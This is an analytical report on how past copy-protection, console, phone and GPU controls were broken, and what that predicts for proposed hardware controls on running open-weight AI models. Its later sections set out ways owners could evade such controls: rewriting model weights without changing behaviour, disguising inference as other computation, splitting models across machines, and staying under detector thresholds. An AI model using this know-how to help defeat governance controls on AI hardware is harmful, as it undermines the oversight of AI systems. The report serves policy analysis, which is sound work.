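Nvidia often sells the same chip in a gaming card and in a professional card that costs several times as much, and it uses software to reserve some features for the professional card. Its virtual GPU software, for example, divides one card among several virtual machines on the same computer. Nvidia supported this only on professional and data-centre cards and charged for a licence.

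In 2021 a developer published a tool that enabled Nvidia's vGPU feature, which lets virtual machines share a graphics card, on many gaming cards. The driver decided whether to offer the feature by reading the card's model number, so the tool substituted the number of a professional card with the same chip. The tool did not work on the RTX 30 series, where the feature relied on hardware support that Nvidia had not enabled in gaming cards.

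In March 2021 Nvidia dropped a related restriction. Its gaming driver used to stop with an error when it detected that it was running in a virtual machine, and owners had long avoided this by hiding the signs of the virtual machine.

Nvidia has kept a restriction that relies on licence terms, not technology. Since late 2017, the licence for its gaming driver has forbidden using the software in data centres, though the original wording made an exception for blockchain processing, which includes mining. A cloud company with customers and lawyers has reason to obey the clause, but the clause has little bearing on someone with one card at home.

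## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases. The time runs to the first public break, and some controls may have fallen earlier in private.

| Case | Method of control | Launch to first public break | Did one break serve everyone? | Could the maker repair it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module | Chip records start-up and seals keys | About 9 years, from the specification | No, each chip has its own keys | Partly, with new firmware | Standard in PCs; blocks no software, but some games require it |
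| Broadcast flag | Legal duty to obey a mark in the signal | Never took effect | Untested | Untested | A court struck it down in 2005 |
| HDCP 1 | Encrypted video cable | 10 years 7 months | Yes | No, only in new devices | Still in almost every television |
| AACS (HD DVD and Blu-ray) | Encrypted discs, revocable keys | 8 months | Yes, for discs already on sale | Only on later discs | People still copy discs; new PCs have no licensed player for Ultra HD ones |
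| Four consoles, 2001 to 2017 | Signed software | 6 months to 5 years 9 months | Varied | Mostly only in later hardware | Makers also used bans and lawsuits |
| Xbox One | Signed software on a glitch-resistant chip | 12 years 4 months | No, and it works only on the original model | No | Start-up lock outlasted the console's production |
| iPhone | Signed software | 11 days | Yes, for a given model and iOS version | Usually, with an update | No public jailbreak for current phones |
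| Android attestation | Services ask for proof of the phone's state | No reliable date | A leaked key does, until Google revokes it | Yes, on Google's servers | Altered phones run anything but lose some apps |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Card recognises mining and slows it | 19 days | Yes, as a driver to download | Partly, in new cards and drivers | Nvidia removed it after 20 months |

The time to the first break is a poor measure of a system's strength. HDCP has the second-longest time in the table despite having one of the weakest designs. Cryptographers had exposed its flaw by 2001, but pirates had little reason to exploit it. Nintendo's GameCube also had weak protection, yet lasted about a year. Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, attributed this to the more powerful Xbox, which came out at about the same time and which hackers worked on first.

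### Copies that spread and tools that expire

Biddle and colleagues presented their argument about copying networks at a workshop in 2002. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed film, song or program in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

If all three hold, one unprotected copy can supply everybody, and copy protection can only delay its appearance. Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

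The argument fits films on DVD and Blu-ray well, and console games nearly as well. HDCP fits differently, since the films it protected had already been copied off the discs. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that hacking tools are files too and spread over the same networks. The programs that removed Nvidia's limiter spread this way.

But tools, unlike decrypted films, can stop working. A film that someone decrypted in 2007 still plays on any computer, while the 2013 jailbreak for iOS 6 does nothing on a phone with a newer system, because Apple can change the phone. The argument is therefore weakest for the iPhone and for Android attestation, where the maker keeps updating what the tool has to defeat. It also barely applies to the Xbox One, because someone has to solder each console even if instructions for the attack spread freely.

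Biddle and colleagues thought the value of copy protection depended on how quickly copies travel. If users shared only within small, isolated groups, even a scheme that a single break could defeat everywhere would be highly effective. Lawsuits had already shut down central music servers and Napster, the first big file-sharing service, so Biddle and colleagues considered what would happen if the law closed every large network. They expected friends and classmates to go on sharing privately, with a few enthusiasts carrying popular files from one group to the next.

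*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* advises sellers to compete with piracy on convenience and price, because a protected song is less useful to its buyer than a pirated one. The music business eventually did roughly this. *Copyright and DRM* describes how power over recorded music passed from record companies to Apple, Spotify and Amazon as listeners moved to streaming.

### Letting hobbyists in

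Michael Steil, who had earlier written about the Xbox's mistakes, argued as a guest in fail0verflow's 2010 talk that consoles get hacked when their makers shut hobbyists out. The claim is usually credited to the group, but in DLA Piper's transcript, *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, Steil says he is not a member. He told the audience that "Linux is inevitable", meaning that either the maker supports it or hackers install it anyway.

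His evidence was a table of devices released since 1999. For eleven of them, hackers took between one day (the iPad) and a year (the GameCube and the Xbox 360) to break the device, with a median of three months. The PlayStation 3 took four years, and it was the only one of these twelve whose maker had let owners install Linux. (Sony had also sold a Linux kit for the PlayStation 2, but Steil gave no time for that console.) Steil proposed counting the PlayStation 3's time from when Sony released a model without Linux, which cut it to 12 months, about the same as the Xbox 360. In his article, he also guessed that hackers would never have broken the PlayStation 3 if Sony had kept the feature.

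Steil warned the audience that correlation is not causation, with good reason. His case rests on one console, and he chose when to start measuring how long it lasted after seeing the result. He counted the Xbox 360 as broken after 12 months because of a flaw that Microsoft soon fixed, while a method that worked on every model took almost six years. Readers of his article also disputed his statement that nobody in his original table had hacked a device in order to play copied games. They pointed out that he had left out the Xbox 360's altered disc drives, which served only that purpose. Steil conceded that the company that sold the first PlayStation 3 jailbreak seemed to have had copying in mind.

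Later consoles offer a better test, because Steil made his claim before they existed:

| Console | Could owners run their own programs? | Launch to first public break of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 4 | No | About 2 years |
| Switch | No | 13 months |
| PlayStation 5 | No | 23 months |
| Switch 2 | No | 16 months, if reports are right |
| Xbox One | Yes, from 2016 | More than 10 years |

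The PlayStation 4 date comes from fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*, written after the group had shown Linux running on the console but had not released the attack. Mirchandani (2026) reported in October, in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, that hackers had broken the Switch 2 with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, although the method had limitations and was "not a one-click hack". The Xbox One figure is measured up to the 2024 attack on its app environment, which is a fairer comparison than the 2026 attack on its start-up process.

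The pattern is what Steil predicted, but the only open console was also the best protected and sold far fewer units than the PlayStation 4. Its security had already held for more than two years when owners became able to run their own programs on it. The PlayStation 4's security lasted about as long, and that of the other three consoles failed sooner.

The hobbyists also turned out to be fewer than Steil's argument suggests. On the Wii, fail0verflow had built a large community of people who wrote their own programs. When the group published its PlayStation 3 attacks, practically everyone who used them wanted copied games. Before releasing anything for the Wii U, it asked for volunteers to work on Linux, and nobody with the right experience volunteered. Letting people run their own software on a console may still keep away the few who are skilled enough to break it, since that is often what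 they want. It does much less to satisfy the larger number who would use the break.

Microsoft seems to be trying a more open approach again. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) reports that Microsoft's new Xbox Labs division is embracing people who modify games and get round console restrictions, and that this could benefit the company's next console, Project Helix.

### How much of the device the maker controls

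Design explains more of the differences, though consoles with more protections did not always last longer. In their talk, bushing and colleagues compared four consoles on 14 security features, such as encrypted memory and a separate security processor. The original Xbox had four of them, the Wii eight, and the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 nine each. Yet in Steil's table, the Wii was hacked after one month and the Xbox after four. The PlayStation 3 had a chain of trust, a hypervisor and a security processor, but Sony made all of them irrelevant by reusing a random number.

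Controls are stronger when they cover every stage from the boot ROM upwards. HDCP protected only the cable, early AACS players kept their keys in ordinary PC memory, and Nvidia's limiter detected one kind of program on a card that otherwise ran anything. In each case, people attacked the unprotected parts around the control. The Xbox One and recent iPhones check every stage from the first instruction, which leaves attackers no unprotected stage to start from. However, a flaw in the boot ROM is permanent, as it was on early Switches and on the iPhone models from the 4S to the X.

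Keys unique to each unit limit the damage from a leak. Someone who extracts the secrets of one TPM can open only that machine, whereas the original Xbox's shared key opened every console. Unique keys do nothing against a bug in code that every unit runs, which is why the Switch's boot ROM flaw worked on millions of consoles. The keys must also be independent. Each HDCP device had its own set, but 40 sets were enough to rebuild the master key used to generate them all.

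Updates gave Apple an advantage that Nvidia lacked. Apple can fix a bug within days and then refuse to sign the old system, but Nvidia could not stop miners from keeping their old drivers. Apple cannot make owners install an update, but owners who decline gradually lose apps and security fixes.

The best evidence that design matters comes from changes within one product, where the owners and the games stay the same. Owners of early Switches could bypass the console's protections with a cable and a download. After Nintendo moved to a revised chip, owners of the newer consoles needed a modchip and a soldering iron. Similarly, the attack on the 2013 Xbox One has not worked on the One S.

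### Something to lose

Dependence on a service makes breaking a device's protections less useful to its owner, even when it doesn't prevent the break. Android is the clearest case, since many owners can unlock their phones without hacking but may lose a banking app if they do. Prado calls the console version of this "service lock-in" and says makers added it after they learned that technical protections were not enough.

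Such a control can work with very simple technology. Anderson recalls in *Copyright and DRM* that in 1981 he worked for a company whose stock-control program displayed a fault number every few months and told the customer to ring technical support. The number was an encrypted licence number, and if the customer was entitled to the program, staff gave out a password that kept it running. Anyone who understood the trick could easily have removed it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who rang support. In 2008 Anderson suggested that running software on the seller's own servers might be the ultimate copy protection, and in 2020 he wrote that the industry had converged on this approach.

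Controls that depend on an online service are also easier to repair. In May 2025, Google tightened attestation by changing how it reached its verdicts, without recalling any phones. Console makers can similarly restrict access to online play, which Sony did to push PlayStation 3 owners to install repaired software.

Withholding a service doesn't control owners who don't want it enough. Microsoft's mass ban of 2009 showed that many Xbox 360 owners had accepted or underestimated the risk of being banned. Miners needed nothing from Nvidia once they had a card and a working driver. A decrypted film plays without any service.

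### Soldering and downloading

Suppose 100,000 owners want to remove a lock. If the break is a download, they can all have it within days, as happened on a much larger scale with the iOS 6 jailbreak. If each machine needs soldering, and a technician can do ten a day for 250 working days a year, the work would take 40 technicians a full year. Customers must be able to find those technicians, so the maker's lawyers can find them too. Nintendo's court wins were largely against businesses of this kind.

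Some breaks fall in between, such as those for early Switches and for iPhones with the 2019 boot ROM flaw, which have to be reapplied over a cable after each restart. This is little trouble for an enthusiast but probably puts off most other people.

The few available figures suggest that owners weigh the work of getting around the controls against the reward. Cydia's founder estimated that it was on about 10% of iPhones and iPod Touches in 2009. The Homebrew Channel, also free to download, was on about 1.4% of Wiis. The Xbox 360s banned in 2009 were equal to about 3 to 5% of Microsoft's online members, although most of their owners had needed someone to alter each console's disc drive. The alteration let them play copied games, whereas the Homebrew Channel mostly offered hobbyists' programs. These figures measure different things, and some come from interested parties.

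Requiring attackers to modify each device separately does little to protect content, because one owner who solders an Xbox One can share the decrypted games with everybody. The requirement is more effective at controlling what machines can run, because modifying one leaves nearly all the others locked.

A break that has to be done by hand on each machine can also be replaced later by one that people can download. Owners of the first Xbox needed a chip to get around its protection until someone found the saved-game bugs. The same change took much longer on the Xbox 360. The reset glitch, available from 2011, required soldering, but this October a developer called Grimdoomer released Peer Pressure, a software-only break that survives a restart. The console was almost 21 years old by then, and Microsoft had stopped making it long before. Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the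 Xbox 360 after 20 years*, says the break gets past the hypervisor by exploiting the delays of a mechanical hard drive.

### Limits of the sample

Nine cases are too few to separate four explanations, especially since makers tend to combine the measures. The Xbox One, for example, had the strongest hardware security, a legal way for hobbyists to run their own software, an online service and fewer owners than its rival. The cases are also not independent, since Microsoft designed the Xbox One after studying how hackers had broken the Xbox 360.

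The cases over-represent famous failures, because hackers give talks about the devices they break, and few people write up a device that nobody managed to open or thought worth opening. One such device is the bank security module that Anderson's students failed to break physically. But some controls probably fell earlier than the table shows, because some breaks are kept private. SlySoft did not publish the Blu-ray keys it used, and exploit brokers pay researchers to keep iPhone flaws secret.

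The attackers also differed greatly. *Tamper Resistance* gives an old IBM classification that divides them into clever outsiders, insiders with specialist knowledge, and funded organisations that can assemble teams. Nearly all the console hackers were clever outsiders, while the iPhone also faced funded organisations. The miners who attacked Nvidia's limiter were clever outsiders too, but they had a daily income at stake. A control that stopped hobbyists might not have stopped people who lost money every day it worked.

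Attackers also now have AI tools. Barr describes "script kiddies", people who rely on tools they could not write themselves, using AI to take consoles apart, and Codex reportedly helped to break the Switch 2. If AI speeds up the search for flaws, the same designs might be broken sooner today than the times in the table suggest. AI may also help makers find flaws faster, and no published comparison yet shows which side gains more.

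## What the record predicts for hardware controls on running open models

No government is known to require graphics cards to check which AI models their owners run, and no card maker builds in such a check voluntarily. A few people have proposed controls that would reach personal computers, but the measures closest to becoming law in the United States cover data-centre chips, which can cost $40,000 each and are rarely found in private homes.

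### Proposals that reach personal computers

The most direct proposal, from 2026, would have graphics cards load a model only if it carried a certificate of compliance with a safety standard, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The check would be built into CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use Nvidia's cards. The proposer worried that people can run open-weight models without the monitoring that AI companies apply on their own servers, and can retrain them to remove their safeguards.

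As the proposer acknowledged, nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe, so the certificate might show only that the weights are the ones the developer released. In that case, hobbyists could not run harmless versions they had adapted themselves. The proposer suggested limiting the rule to the most capable models.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. It regulates chip factories and data centres but leaves today's PCs and phones alone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, working together. The concern is that output of these devices might grow until someone could gather that much hardware unnoticed. If output were heading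 for about twice its current level, governments would cap it, have makers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both. At current growth rates, output would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

A chip that cannot train a model might still run one, so a control that blocks training is not a ban on inference. Under Plan A, the two governments would stop large companies from training new open models after 2030, but nobody would search private computers for the old ones.

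*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concentrates on data-centre chips. It says that limited mechanisms on consumer cards might be useful if the United States puts those cards under export control, but that a better solution would be for chip makers to make their consumer and data-centre designs more different.

### The chip bills and Nvidia's location tool

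According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips, began work on a bill to verify the location of exported AI chips and to stop those without a valid export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he sponsors with the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, pursues only location verification.

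One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, it is at most 1,000 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot shorten this delay, but could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and installing it in a computer near the server.

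As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act covered chips in an export-control class that includes a few of the most powerful gaming cards. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, is narrower. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, to cover chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. These clauses leave the department's other powers unchanged.

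By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep the act in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

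Foster is still pursuing his second aim. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced graphics chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could build the tracking proposed in the current bill. Nvidia's industry association had called that tracking "potentially infeasible" in March.

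Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as opt-in software for data-centre operators (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*) and does not use GPS (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but it has not said what happens to customers who do not comply (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

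Foster's planned bill, the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool are all aimed at advanced data-centre chips. The Act and the tool deal with where a chip is and who has it, and neither is designed to identify which model the chip is running.

### Why a published model differs from an encrypted film

A film studio can decide which players get a decryption key, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights unencrypted and has no key to withhold or revoke. Biddle and colleagues argued that copy protection fails once an unprotected copy of a film gets out, and an open-weight model is available in unprotected form from the day of its release.

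A hardware control therefore has to act on the computation. It can allow only approved computations, or try to recognise forbidden ones. Both are difficult because many other programs use matrix multiplication, and some games run neural networks on the graphics card to sharpen each frame.

The owner can also change a model's file without changing its behaviour. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by 4, replaces any negative result with zero, and then multiplies by 5. An input of 3 becomes 12 and then 60. If the owner doubles the first weight to 8 and halves the second to 2.5, the same input becomes 24 and then 60, and every other input also gives the same answer as before. The file has changed, so its fingerprint would no longer match any on a list of forbidden files.

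Real models have billions of weights and allow many more changes of this sort. An owner can reorder the weights, round them, or keep the file encrypted until the program needs it.

Owners can also split a model's layers between two computers, so that neither graphics card holds the whole model, or run it without a graphics card. An ordinary desktop processor can read roughly 90 GB a second from memory. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion weights for each token, which take up about 1.9 GB at 5 bits each, so memory speed limits it to at most 90 ÷ 1.9, or about 47, tokens a second. The actual speed would be well below that but could still be usable. A hardware rule would therefore have to cover ordinary processors as well as graphics cards.

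Ethereum miners could not change their calculation in this way, but the owner of a language model can, because she doesn't need anyone else to accept its output and can tolerate small errors in it. Disguising the calculation slows it somewhat and takes skill, but once one person has built the disguise into an open-source program, everybody else can download it.

### Cards that load only certified models

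The precedents for this design are consoles and the iPhone, whose makers have for years restricted what most owners can run. But those makers approve programs, whereas under the 2026 proposal, data would need approval. A driver can check a model's certificate only if it can identify the data as a model. An open-source program could present the model's weights as input for a physics simulation, and the driver could not reliably detect this from the file.

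The web comparison does not help here because browser users want certificates checked, to avoid impostors, while a card would check them against its owner's wishes. The owner can look for another driver, program or card.

To close the gap, the maker would have to approve every program that runs on the card and reject any that performs general arithmetic on data the user supplies. This would rule out much of the software that scientists and programmers buy these cards to run. It would also affect current web browsers, which can let a web page run its own code on the graphics card. Every stage of start-up, from the boot ROM onwards, would have to resist attack. Makers of other processors would have to adopt the same rules, or buyers would switch to their products.

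The proposer expected owners to accept the check because new cards need recent versions of CUDA, and the largest future models would run efficiently only on those cards. That may be true of the largest models, but Apple's computers do not use CUDA, and some older ones can already run Qwen4.

A certificate check in the driver alone would very probably fail within weeks. The evidence is strong, because Nvidia's mining limiter was also backed by signed firmware, and the company's own test driver still disabled it after 19 days. A complete allowlist could probably stop most owners from running unapproved software for years, as Apple's has. That prediction is less certain, because it assumes people would buy a PC that works like a console, and few bought Windows RT devices.

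### Cards that recognise a model at work

Inference has a recognisable pattern because the program reads a large set of weights from memory for every token and may run for hours. A detector could look for that pattern and slow the graphics card, as Nvidia's limiter did with cryptocurrency mining.

Nvidia had an easier task with mining. It had to detect only one fixed algorithm, and halving the speed hurt miners because they mined for profit. A model that writes 40 tokens a second would still write 20 at half speed, which is faster than most people read. Someone using a model for a cyberattack could let it run overnight. To be effective, a control on inference would have to slow it by perhaps 90% or stop it.

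A penalty that severe makes every mistake serious. If 50 million people each used their cards once a day for something legitimate, and the detector wrongly reacted to one session in 10,000, a game or video export would nearly stop for 5,000 customers every day. The maker could make the detector less sensitive, but then owners could stay just below its threshold, as NBMiner's users did.

Detection would work only if its designers found a feature of inference that owners could not easily disguise. The maker would also have to keep its internal drivers from leaking and stop people from using old ones, and other processors would need the same detector. Very likely, at least one of these conditions would fail and a free workaround would appear within months. There is only one close precedent, the limits on mining, but most of the differences between mining and inference make inference harder to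 police.

A limit in the hardware would last longer, as the small memory of Nvidia's CMP 170HX did. A government could cap the memory of consumer cards, which would keep large models from fitting on any single card. People could still get around the cap, since workshops in China have fitted bigger memory chips to some gaming cards, but each card takes skilled work.

A memory cap would also burden video editors, 3D artists and researchers, and it would have to cover desktop machines whose processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. It would become less effective as developers fit more capable models into less memory.

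### Services that ask for proof

Attestation on Android phones lets apps refuse to work if the owner has modified the phone's software. Websites could similarly require proof that a visitor's computer runs only approved software. This might restrict what a model can do to other people, because an AI agent has to reach somebody else's computer to send messages, buy things or break into a network.

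Websites could require visitors to prove that their device runs approved software, but this would work only if most important sites took part and attackers had no second, approved device. The second condition would easily fail, because someone could run the model on an unrestricted PC and pass its output through an ordinary phone. Serious attackers also target systems that ask visitors for no proof. Google's 2023 plan for a similar check failed because other browser makers and developers objected.

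Attestation would almost certainly not affect offline use. How much it could restrict agents is unknown, since nobody has tried it for that purpose at scale. It would be more useful for supporting a local lock, because owners might leave the lock in place for fear of losing access to their bank or games.

### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a renewable cryptographic permit without which a chip stops or slows down. In the design that CNAS sketches for data-centre chips, it works like this:

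1. A security module on the chip checks at intervals that the chip's firmware is valid and up to date and that its licence has not expired.
2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues the next licence for that particular chip.
3. If the firmware is out of date or no licence arrives, the module blocks the chip.

A regulator could decline to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or of an owner who refused a legally required check. CNAS notes that some commercial hardware already uses such licences. Chris Rohlf, a security engineer who reviewed the CNAS proposal and a similar one from the RAND Corporation, points out that Intel has sold products with features that could be switched on remotely. No maker of consumer computers has tried such licences on a large scale. The nearest examples are the stock-control program from 1981 that stopped until the customer phoned for a password, and Nintendo's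 claim that it may disable a Switch 2.

Expiring licences would solve a problem that Nvidia failed to solve in 2022, when miners kept their old drivers. If every licence lasted 90 days, owners would have to install a fix within 90 days or their cards would stop working. This would also have helped Microsoft with consoles whose owners stayed offline.

A licence approves a machine and its owner, but the issuer would not know what an offline PC was computing, so it would have no reason to refuse renewal unless the card reported on its user. Such reporting would be far more intrusive than anything in the current bills. A licence could therefore control open models only by keeping an allowlist or a detector up to date, and an owner who defeated the security module would avoid both controls.

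Nvidia opposes remote shutdown controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that they create a single point of failure that hostile hackers could exploit, and listed hospital scanners and air-traffic systems among the machines that contain its chips. It compared the controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages and in which researchers found serious flaws.

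The comparison with the Clipper Chip is loose, because the chip was meant to reveal secrets and a licence only stops a machine. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips without conditions, and its mining limiter had restricted what customers could do with their cards. Nvidia's main point is still sound, because anyone who stole the licensing key could keep unlicensed cards running, and a failure of the licence server could stop everyone else's. Nvidia's secrets have leaked before, when hackers broke into the company in 2022 and published two of its code-signing certificates. Criminals soon used them to sign malware.

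Predictions about operating licences are the least certain, because the consumer record contains nothing similar. On a well-designed chip with separate keys, a licence check might keep most owners compliant for years. The main uncertainty is whether customers would buy a home computer that stops working without permission while alternatives exist.

### Machines already in use

All of these designs apply only to new machines, unless owners agree to install the control on old ones. If owners replace 15% of the unrestricted machines each year, a machine lasts between six and seven years on average. After one year 85% of the unrestricted machines remain, and after five years 44% (0.85⁵) remain. The table shows how these shares depend on the replacement rate.

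| Replaced each year | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 15% | 61% | 44% | 20% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 6% |

If 20 million home machines could run a useful model when the rule took effect, almost 9 million of them would still be unrestricted after five years at the 15% rate. These rates are assumptions, and the real figures could be higher because people often sell or give away a computer when they replace it, as miners did with their cards, so the old one stays in use. Buyers might also rush to get unrestricted machines before the deadline.

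The control would also take time to design. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to secure data-centre chips adequately. If consumer chips took as long and work began in January 2027, the first restricted cards would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031. If 15% of the remaining older machines then went out of use each year, 44% would still be in use five years later, between mid-2033 and early 2036.

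Old hardware normally matters less as software grows more demanding, but with open models it may matter more, because developers keep producing models that do more with the same memory. A five-year-old laptop can run a better model today than it could when it was new, and its owner only has to download a new file.

### Delay as a benefit

Supporters of hardware controls can accept all this and still argue that a temporary or partial control is worthwhile. Console locks were useful even though they didn't last forever, and a control on open models could be too. It might need to hold only for the year or two that software companies would take to fix the flaws a new model could exploit.

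In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 6 to 12 months, if trends held. That would be between January and July 2027, at least a year before any newly designed consumer card could reach the shops, so controls built into new cards would come too late for those models. A hardware rule might still help with later models, but only if they needed new hardware.

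The largest models are a better target for hardware controls. Few people own machines that can run one the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open, and sellers can identify them. A company that wants to serve many users at once needs far more equipment. Astral Codex Ten argues that combining many small chips is very inefficient. It reports that the largest successful training run spread over scattered machines, which used AI chips rather than home PCs, reached about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models. Hardware controls would still not reach small open models, which are improving.

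Few companies design advanced chips, and even fewer make them. CNAS counts this as a major advantage, because a small group of allied countries could put a mechanism into every leading AI chip. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules with American regulation of addictive medicines, which relies on registering and inspecting factories and pharmacies. It argues that chip factories would be easier to supervise because there are fewer of them. The same concentration would help a government regulate consumer graphics cards, since most use chips from Nvidia, AMD or Intel.

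But Rohlf (2024) points out that unless every sufficiently powerful chip contains the control, people who want to avoid it will buy one that doesn't. China is investing heavily in making its own chips. His point applies more strongly to inference at home, which can run on much weaker chips.

### Whether data-centre controls would hold

CNAS supports its case with security features that companies already use, such as the iPhone's limits on apps, the TPM checks in online games and Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres. Its report also reviews the track record of similar technology. Rohlf thinks the examples in that review are good and singles out the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which has largely withstood attack in recent years. The iPhone's record is one of the best available, but well-funded attackers still break into iPhones.

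Rohlf sees a strong resemblance between these proposals and DRM but doubts that the comparison holds, because a government trying to get around export controls would invest far more than people who jailbreak phones. He therefore wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, which is impossible if one flaw in the control's code unlocks them all.

Owners of home computers are weaker attackers than governments, but they benefit from each other's work, because a hobbyist who found a flaw would probably publish it, while a foreign government would probably keep it secret. A flaw in shared code is therefore at least as serious on consumer cards.

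Physical attacks published in 2025 exposed weaknesses in the protections of both server processors and AI chips. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacked the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, which the attacks exploited. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, and TEE.fail showed that such keys could also undermine the proof that an Nvidia AI chip was running in protected mode.

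Intel and AMD had never claimed that these enclaves would withstand someone with physical access. That limit is acceptable for a cloud company that guards its own building, but not for a control meant to restrict the machine's owner. CNAS had written in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies generally do not defend against a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

Lennart Heim, who studies computing power as a tool of AI policy, has also urged caution about relying on mechanisms inside exported chips, because their owners may eventually bypass them. In an article listed by CNAS, he and Janet Egan argued that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. A rented chip stays in a building the provider controls, so the provider can end the customer's access without relying on a mechanism inside the chip. This approach doesn't work for computers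 that people already own.

CNAS proposes making tampering visible. A chip might carry a seal that shows permanent damage if someone opens it, and inspectors would visit periodically. The chip then doesn't have to resist every attack, because the owner risks being caught. This design seems the most promising for data centres, which are large, few in number and dependent on suppliers and permits. Under Huizenga's amendment, regular on-site audits are one way to comply.

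Inspecting computers in homes would be harder. An inspector who checked ten a day for 250 days a year would need 400 years to check a million. In many countries she would also need a warrant for each visit, and a broken seal might only mean that the owner had replaced a fan.
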